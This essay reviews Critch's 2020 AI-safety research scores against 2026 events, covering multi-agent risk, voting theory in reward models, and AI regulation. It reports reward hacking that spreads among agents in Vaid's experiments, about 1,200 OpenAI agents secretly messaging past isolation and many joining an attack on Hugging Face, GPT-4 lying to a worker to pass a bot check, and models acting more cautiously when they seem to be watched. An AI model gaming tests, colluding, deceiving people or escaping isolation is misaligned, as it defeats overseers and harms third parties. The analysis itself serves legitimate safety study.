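Agents can also learn bad habits from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six of the most advanced models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

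Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A company that tested the model only by itself would have measured the 7% rate and missed this effect.

Catching the cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Vaid thinks agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and the agents often gave that reason themselves. A rejected cheat isn't permission, but it still shows other agents how to pass a test that honest code always fails. It may help to keep rejected cheats where other agents can't read them.

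Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the round after its first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. But warnings worked poorly once the record had marked a cheat as accepted. In those cases, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

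The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so we can learn little from the percentages about how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. When shown a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is good evidence for Christiano's view that aligning individual systems would solve many problems that look social, since cheating can't spread through a group of agents that won't cheat. But the result covers only one model and one kind of opportunity to cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

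None of this required joint training. The agents were released models whose internal settings stayed fixed, and they influenced each other only through what they read.

### The 1,200 agents

The largest known case of agents organising themselves happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated even though OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. The agents discovered that they could leave each other messages through a software service they all used. Over about five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

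Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents therefore shared the problem of how to get a passing mark without a real solution, and they divided up the work. One agent became a coordinator and, at its busiest, gave out about a tenth of all assignments. The group developed its own signals for claiming or stopping a job. Some agents ran experiments that could have spoiled their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others.

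These agents cooperated extremely well on something they should have refused to do, whereas the agents in the fishing experiments failed to cooperate when they should have. We would admire the same cooperation in people working on a vaccine. Hammond and colleagues would probably call it collusion, although they use the word mainly for settings where agents are supposed to compete. It also resembles Critch's warning about a fleet of fast machines cooperating in a way that left people out, except that OpenAI owned all the machines in this case.

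The incident supports both sides of the argument between Critch and Christiano. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their tasks. A better-aligned agent would have refused or told someone, so making each agent safer would have helped a great deal. But Wijk and colleagues also found that the group reached goals no agent could have reached alone, so a test of one agent would have underestimated the danger. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot".

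### Danger, neglect and usefulness

Critch deserves credit for expecting interaction to be a major source of risk when the most advanced AI systems mostly worked alone. The evidence so far can't confirm Critch's stronger view that problems other than single misaligned systems make up the largest share of existential risk. The fishing groups were simulations, Vaid's agents cheated on programming exercises, and the Hugging Face attack involved one company's agents, many of which were already willing to break the rules. Nobody has yet observed a disaster among obedient agents with different owners, whether of the kind imagined in the production web or the slower loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues described. But such agents are only beginning to interact in large numbers, so the lack of a disaster isn't very reassuring.

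Critch's forecast for neglect looks wrong. A straight line between his scores gives 1.6 at the end of 2026, which would mean that technical progress had nearly caught up with the need. He expected the field to keep growing because agents that train together can make AI more capable by setting one another increasingly difficult challenges, but language models became capable mainly in other ways. Meanwhile, companies began running thousands of agents, so the need grew much faster than the research. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation was still asking for basic work on how groups of agents fail and how to monitor them, in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). A score of 5 or 6 seems fairer, and would mean that the field is more neglected, in Critch's sense, than it was in 2020.

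It is harder to say whether the field's work has helped. Critch's score of 2 looks about right if we count only training methods, because there is little sign that methods like LOLA have made today's agents safer. But he gave that score because he expected companies to use the research heavily to run their fleets, and as far as outsiders can tell, they have hardly needed it.

Christiano, too, was struck by how far Critch had placed social choice above multi-agent learning, and said that his own first guess would have been a different order. Sammy Martin, a commenter on the forum, suggested another way the research could help. If experiments showed learning agents coordinating in some damaging way, people could write a regulation against it before more powerful systems arrived. Martin's suggestion has held up only in part. Vaid's experiments showed that agents copy cheats that had been rejected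 and that testing agents one at a time can be badly misleading, and a company or regulator could act on both findings. But those experiments used language models and programming problems, not agents that had learned together. The older field of multi-agent learning contributed most clearly to the shared-resource experiments, which borrowed some of its measurements.

If we give the field some credit for those tests, the score should be a little higher, perhaps 3. It shouldn't be much higher while researchers know so little about how to encourage useful cooperation without also encouraging collusion. Critch singled out cooperation between separately trained agents with competing aims, and that part of the field has barely been tested in practice. According to the foundation's announcement, most groups of agents today still work for a single owner. The foundation expects market forces to solve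 only some of the problems that arise when agents with different owners meet. A company has good reasons to stop its own agents from obstructing each other, but less reason to pay for research that mainly protects people who are not its customers.

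## Social choice: did theories of group decision come to shape AI systems?

Critch gave computational social choice 7 out of 10 for helpfulness because he thought technology companies would need it as they came under pressure over decisions that affect whole societies. He forecast that its neglect score would fall only from 5 in 2020 to 4 in 2030.

Since 2020, companies have asked members of the public how AI should behave, and theorists have shown that a standard way of training chatbots already works like a vote. But public input has changed only a few details of the systems people use, and the companies chose which details.

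Critch didn't think voting methods would be enough. He referred readers to Seth Baum's *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020), which argued that society has no single view for an AI system to adopt. Designers have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each decision can change what the system does. For example, future generations will live with the results, but designers can't survey them. Baum also argued that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI system, because it can't work out what society wants until they have been made.

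### The "alignment revolution"

Critch based the score on a five-step forecast, which began once companies could build AI that was powerful enough to transform the economy and did what each user wanted.

| Critch's forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies come under pressure to sell the technology instead of hoarding it | Happened, although companies also keep some systems for internal use |
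| It spreads widely through society | Well under way |
| Society becomes too complicated for people to follow | Visible in some groups of AI agents, but not yet in the economy as a whole |
| People need algorithms to hold other algorithms accountable | Companies use AI to monitor their own agents, but there is no public equivalent |
| Money and influence move towards research on society's values, especially social choice | Only slightly |

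Critch called the public equivalent an "algorithmic government". He presented the last step more as a hope than a prediction. He also thought existing laws were much better than the replacements many computer scientists proposed.

The technology spread before it met his starting condition, that AI systems reliably do what people want. A chatbot that flatters its users doesn't meet that condition, and neither does an agent that breaks into a health agency's computers. This makes social choice less useful for now, because a company that can't get a model to follow the company's rules will also struggle to get it to follow rules chosen by the public.

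### How a reward model counts votes

The reward models behind most chatbots learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. People often disagree because they want different things, but the usual training method treats disagreement as noise, as if everyone were judging by the same standard.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, in that case, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, with three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and none to the last.

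Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Voters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% who rank A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% who rank B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

A would beat either rival by 60% to 40% in a straight vote, but B wins the Borda count because nobody ranks it last.

An answer's average points equal the average number of rivals that voters rank below it, and training adjusts the rewards until the predicted number of wins matches the real one. If we set A's reward at 0, B's and C's are about 0.31 and −1.24. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A.

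Further training makes this small error much larger. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has strength β = 0.1, perfect training multiplies the odds of B against A by about 21. A chatbot that was equally likely to give either answer would then choose B over A about 95% of the time.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a separate reward for every answer. Real reward models see few comparisons and have to generalise from them, so they follow the Borda count only approximately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traced the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Mathematicians knew the result long before chatbots existed, but developers had paid little attention to what it meant for people with conflicting values.

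Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they train the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none. The step therefore changes the winner from B to A, though engineers may think of it as cleaning the data.

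It isn't obvious which answer should win. The Borda count favours compromises that few people strongly dislike, which may be sensible for a chatbot that everyone has to share. Its critics say it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Voting theory can't settle that disagreement, but it does show developers that the method they chose favours one side.

### Copies, tactics and strong feelings

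Under the Borda count, adding a worse copy of an option can make that option win, which matters more for chatbots than for elections. Suppose C is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. A would win with 60% if A and B were the only options, but adding C makes B the winner, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Voting theorists call such near-copies clones. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, pointed out that clones are rare in many ordinary votes but common among a chatbot's possible answers. A language model can produce dozens of versions of the same reply, and their number may depend mostly on how engineers sampled them. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. Somebody still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours,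 and replies that differ only by the word "not" may have opposite meanings.

People can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If everyone who prefers A pretends that B is the worst answer, ranking them A, C, B, then A now wins with an average score of 1.2, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned that this gives people a reason to lie to the system. Paid labellers probably don't care enough to lie, but members of a political campaign might if they knew that a company was training on users' ratings.

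Some voting rules are harder to manipulate than others. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The average is 5, but the third person can pull it down to 4 by rating the answer 0. The median, or middle rating, is 6 in both cases. But no reasonable voting rule is safe from tactical voting in every situation.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagined a chatbot that advises school students on getting into US colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. Suppose that including the information makes the answer 1 point worse for each of the 80% who don't need it and 50 points better for each of the other 20%. The average benefit is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1, or 9.2 points. But the comparisons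 show only that users prefer to leave it out by four to one, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

No method can reliably recover those averages from comparisons alone. Asking people to rate how strongly they feel would help, but Siththaranjan and colleagues thought it could be dangerous to give the most weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

Their experiments also connected the theory to safety. They used a public dataset in which some labels recorded which of two answers was more helpful and others recorded which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a dangerous answer. A reward model trained on all the labels scored the dangerous answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. The model trained on all the labels did worse because the helpfulness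 labels partly outweighed the harmlessness labels.

To reduce this problem, the researchers trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged the answer by the bottom of its range, so one that was very helpful but possibly harmful now scored badly. The best version preferred the dangerous answer for 13% of the prompts, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The researchers tested reward models rather than finished chatbots, but the results are good evidence that paying attention to disagreement can make systems safer as well as fairer.

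### Choosing a rule on purpose

Conitzer and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They wanted developers to add an explicit voting step to training. A jury, rather than one labeller, would rank a set of answers, and the company would combine the rankings by a published rule and train on the result. The company could choose jurors the way governments choose citizens' assemblies, so that they represent the people the system affects. Most companies had instead hired labellers through online work platforms.

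Making the rule explicit doesn't make it neutral. In another of the paper's examples, 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, C drops out and A beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, uses the results of every two-way contest. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ranked pairs resolves this cycle by dropping the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B comes first. The same ballots can therefore elect any of the three options, depending on the method.

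Some theorists would let a chatbot vary its answers in such cases. A rule called maximal lotteries picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other answer would be preferred to the lottery on average. For these 23 people, it gives A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Halpern and colleagues reported a proof that, under the standard model of how people choose and when developers have only anonymous comparisons, this rule comes close to the best possible guarantee against losing average benefit. But if one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. In the 60/40 example, it would always give A, which 40% of people like least.

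Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple reward model can rank an answer below one that everyone likes less, a failure that voting theorists would not accept. This can happen because the model scores all answers with the same parameters, so fitting other comparisons can reduce the total loss more than ranking this pair correctly. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur.

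If each labeller makes only one comparison and the choices split evenly, the company can't tell whether everyone is indifferent or two groups strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues described results showing that, under some assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell these cases apart. Developers could then choose a rule that protects minorities, which they can't do with one comparison per person.

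Researchers who favour "pluralistic" alignment would stop looking for a single winner. A company could train several reward models for different groups, show users a range of answers, or adapt the system to each person. Adapting it to each person means nobody is outvoted, but it may reinforce what people already believe. Conitzer and colleagues also worried that separate systems with different goals would come into conflict, which is close to Critch's fear about many obedient systems.

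### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the best-documented trial. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI system judges answers against a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how members of the public wrote the list.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates,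 nonsense, insults and off-topic statements.

An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied together the chances that a member of each group would agree with it:

score = chance of agreement in group 1 × chance of agreement in group 2

Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement, 87% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.6. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cut-off in the trial was 0.723, so only the second statement would have got in, although it has slightly less support overall.

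*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is partly fair, since the 14% in the example still lose. But the scoring gave a large minority with distinct views much more power than a simple count would have. The scoring made little difference here because people mostly agreed. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points.

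Huang and colleagues then trained two models in the same way, except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more stress on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
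| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions tested | Higher |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | Higher |

The public model matched people's political opinions less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. It was more likely than the other model to answer factual questions that some people find controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

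This is good evidence that a company can use public input without making its model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public got what it asked for, because the researchers had no direct test of whether the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained with Constitutional AI follow each of their principles. The principles could also conflict, and the researchers left the model to choose between them.

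In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and then set up its own team to work on this. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 difficult prompts and explained the choices. An AI system ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec.

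People agreed with the AI system's rankings about 80% of the time. The main disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI system separately looked for patterns and tested its own proposals. The researcher noticed, but the AI system missed, that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

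Critch had called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people would lose the ability to check the answers. OpenAI admitted a similar concern about its own method, that heavy automation might make the results less legitimate. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised the proposals as their own.

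Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which the company's researchers described in *Science* in 2024, is instead meant to help people agree about political questions. Members of a small group each write down their opinion, and a language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system produces a new one. In experiments with 5,734 participants in Britain, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views tended to move closer together.

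The Habermas Machine contains a real voting rule, so it is the clearest case of social choice theory inside an AI system. But Halpern and colleagues classify it as AI for social choice rather than social choice for AI, since it helps people make decisions and doesn't determine how other AI systems behave. It could still help with Critch's larger aim if citizens used it to agree on rules for AI companies.

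### What reached deployed models

Public input has slightly changed at least one widely used family of models. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* lists Constitutional AI among the training methods for the models Anthropic released in 2024. The company added one principle from the public trial to its constitution, on respecting disability rights, while the public's list had contained 95 ideas. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company expects to keep revising it. It is therefore hard to say what effect the public's principle has on Claude now.

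OpenAI went further, at least in its written rules. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reported that early pilot studies, also with about 1,000 people, had influenced some of the Model Spec's rules by February 2025. After the collective alignment survey, OpenAI agreed to some changes, put off others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. The Spec guides how OpenAI trains its models, so these changes probably affected ChatGPT, but nobody has measured by how much. OpenAI has since reorganised the whole document.

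Both companies gave the public a say over a narrow range of subjects. Huang and colleagues removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution can't give a model the means to do so. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules, which users and developers can't override. One sensible reason is that a survey about single conversations can't reveal dangers such as political manipulation on a huge scale. But people therefore had the least influence over the rules that matter most for safety. The trials covered how a chatbot should talk, not how fast a company should develop more powerful systems or which agents it should run internally.

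These limits support Christiano's doubt, in his 2020 reply to Critch, that computer scientists were the best people to improve institutions. Most of the hard decisions in the trials were about whom to invite, which statements to exclude and whether the company had to accept the result. Experts in surveys, law and politics know more about these questions than experts in voting algorithms do. Even a perfect voting rule is of little use if the company can ignore the outcome.

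Computer scientists have still found things that others probably wouldn't have. For example, a paraphrase can change which answer wins, and noticing this required understanding both voting theory and reward models. Critch also chose his examples well. His 2020 reading list for the field included work by Vincent Conitzer, who co-wrote the 2024 position paper, and Ariel Procaccia, who co-wrote the 2026 survey. The Anthropic trial made it harder for a company to argue that letting the public set rules for a chatbot is impossible, which is what Critch hoped technical research would do.

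A score of 7 still looks too high for what social choice has achieved, and 4 would be easier to defend. Its best result for safety so far is a more cautious reward model, which owes as much to preference learning, which Critch scored at 1, as to social choice. The case for a higher score depends on companies or governments giving members of the public some control over decisions that could endanger them.

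His forecast for neglect has held up better. A straight line between his scores gives 4.4 at the end of 2026, and he was right that the field would struggle to keep up even as it grew. Conitzer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there had been little work connecting social choice to modern AI alignment. Theorists have since made quick progress, but the companies' trials have each asked only about a thousand people for advice on systems that hundreds of millions use. A score of 5, the same as in 2020, seems about right.

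## Did technical research make AI companies accountable?

Critch gave accountability research 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and forecast that its neglect score would fall from 7 in 2020 to 5 in 2030. He gave fairness research a 6 for helpfulness and expected its neglect score to fall from 3 to 2. Both helpfulness scores depend on his theory that governments find it easier to demand something of companies once researchers have shown that companies can do it.

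AI companies have many more public duties in 2026 than they had in 2020. But most of the duties governments created rely on documents, incident reports and audits, which other industries had used for decades. The main technical part is testing for dangerous capabilities, which is not one of Critch's ten research areas. Research has done less to get these rules adopted than Critch expected, but regulators badly need it to check whether companies follow them.

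### What companies could build in private

In 2020, Critch complained that technology companies could develop almost anything in private, even a misaligned superintelligence, while drug companies that worked with viruses had to follow standard safety protocols. Nobody would accept a drug company's assurance that it didn't plan to release a virus and would make up its own safety rules.

Critch hoped researchers would indirectly help to change this. Some already disliked AI systems whose decisions nobody could explain. He thought that if they worked on accountability, they might start to worry that the companies were just as opaque as their products. The field had little earlier research to build on. One paper he listed proposed formal definitions of blame and intention. He disagreed with the definitions but was glad to see them. Another described learning systems that, before they act, issue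 a certificate guaranteeing a limit on how far their performance could fall short of the best possible.

He also praised the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, but pointed out that controlling data would not be enough. DeepMind's program AlphaZero had become superhuman at board games by playing against itself, without any human data. He thought governments would eventually need rules about private computing as well.

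### Europe's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if a company used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations to train the model. Engineers can estimate the total from the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the limit. Companies can calculate this before training starts. But the number of operations is a crude guide to danger, because better methods keep making models more capable with the same amount of computing.

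The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the extra duties for these models, which include notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents. The law, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, also requires companies to test their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Because companies have to keep up as testing methods improve, researchers can raise the legal standard without a new law.

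In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign it decide in advance what level of each risk they will accept, then test their models against those levels. They have two to fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

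The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

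The Commission has little capacity to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Chinese financial outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

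### California and the White House

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how much they involved outside evaluators.

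SB 53 also directly addresses Critch's complaint about private laboratories by requiring developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the definition of a critical incident is narrow, and might well exclude a break-in that hurts nobody, like the one at Australia's Medicare portal.

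The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government check the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

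The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. This order is odd because the auditors may start work a month before there are agreed standards to check against. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

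| Safeguard | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before development | No, but companies must notify the Commission | No | No |
| Safety protocol | Duties in law, details in a voluntary code | Each company writes and publishes its own | Companies set their own minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Commission can evaluate models | Companies disclose any outside evaluation | Companies hire an auditor |
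| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |

A pathogen laboratory still faces much stricter rules than any of these. All three rely on capability tests and on records of how a company manages risk. The two laws add incident reports, which depend on companies monitoring their systems well enough to notice incidents. None of the three requires formal definitions of blame, performance certificates or interpretability. Leaving out interpretability is sensible while the tools are still unreliable.

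### Capability tests came before the rules

To test for a dangerous capability, evaluators choose a harm, such as a cyberattack on a company, and break it into tasks. They give the model suitable tools and many attempts, often with its safeguards off, and compare the results with a limit the AI company set beforehand.

Such tests are better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it can't. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at a task. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so most ten-attempt evaluations would miss the capability. If evaluators see no successes in n independent attempts, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below:

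1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

That limit is 26% after ten attempts and about 1% after 300. Evaluators would need about five million attempts without a failure to confirm, by testing alone, the failure rate of six in ten million from Critch's calculation.

In this field, research came before the rules. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources. The team later became METR. The early versions couldn't do so reliably, but in one exercise the model told an online worker that it had poor eyesight, which persuaded the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published that May by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, including Christiano and Dafoe, argued that developers should run such tests before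 they train and deploy powerful models. In September, Anthropic adopted a policy that tied its safeguards to test results, and in December, EU negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models.

This is what Critch's theory predicts. By the time legislators asked for tests, leading companies were already running them and could hardly call them impossible. The research helps explain what legislators asked for, but it explains less well why they asked. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models, and ChatGPT's success did more than any paper to put one on the agenda.

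Capability testing also fits Critch's theory better than his ranking. Much of the early work came from people who worried about misaligned AI, including Critch's main critic, and they were testing single systems. Critch could reply that he scored only existing fields, and that capability testing hardly existed in 2020. It also fits his definition of accountability research.

### Marking AI-written text

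Legislators sometimes require a technique before it is mature. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, companies must put machine-readable marks in the text, pictures, sound and video that their systems produce. When the EU adopted the Act, marks in pictures were fairly mature, but text was a much harder problem. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December.

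In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, with a new division after each word. The model leans towards green words. A person who doesn't know the rule will choose green about half the time, so a detector only has to count:

score = (green words − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here n is the length of the text, and the score measures how surprising that many green words would be in human writing. If 140 of 200 words are green, the score is 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million texts. If 14 of 20 words are green, the proportion is the same but the score is only 1.8. About one human-written passage in 17 would score at least that high, so that score is too weak to justify accusing anyone. Rewriting a text also removes much of the mark.

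Legislators dealt with these weaknesses by asking for marks only as reliable as is technically feasible. According to 高, more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a code of practice on marking. In August, OpenAI was marking pictures and sound but planned to mark text only as standards matured.

So the EU passed a rule that created demand for research before research had justified the rule. This counts against the idea that a rule must look achievable before anyone will pass it. However, companies can use the feasibility clause as an excuse until good methods exist, so researchers still influence how much the rule achieves.

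### Fairness research and impossible demands

Critch hoped fairness research would do more than meet governance demands. He thought it made computer scientists more aware of the society around them and might discourage companies from deploying dangerous systems too early. He argued that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving all of humanity a say.

One of the field's best-known results shows that some demands can't be met. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. Two groups have 100 applicants each, and the system flags 80% of future defaulters in both.

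| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reliable borrowers flagged | 20% | 5% |

The flags seem fair in that a flag means the same thing in both groups, but unfair in that a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. *Inherent trade-offs in the fair determination of risk scores* (2017), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, is one of the papers Critch recommended. It proved that risk scores face conflicts of this kind unless predictions are perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate.

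No company could satisfy a law that demanded both kinds of fairness. Here, research helps lawmakers by ruling out some demands before they legislate, whereas Critch expected it to make demands look more reasonable.

Fairness research matters most to the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring and lending. Developers of these systems will have to check their data for bias, but the EU has postponed the rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Critch's larger hope has fared worse. Members of the public can now complain to the AI Office about suspected violations, but neither the two laws nor the accord gives them a say in whether a company should build a dangerous system.

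### Are paper trails enough?

Koen Holtman had worked for a company that made medical equipment, some of which contained AI. In the comments on Critch's post, he explained that such companies have to document every step of development and quality control. The regulator can audit these records and keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. He argued that governments could apply the same system to powerful AI without any technical innovation, so activists and politicians didn't need to wait for advances in interpretability, fairness or accountability. He therefore ranked all three fields lower, and thought researchers should learn from how other dangerous industries manage safety.

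Events have mostly supported Holtman. Governments didn't need new computer science to ask for published safety plans, incident reports or board committees. The White House accord's wording on models that break into other systems came after a series of such incidents at three of the companies that signed it. Alarm at those incidents seems to have mattered more than any new proof that companies could prevent them.

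Unlike a medical scanner, an AI model might behave differently when an inspector is watching. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gave leading models the same tasks while changing who they seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

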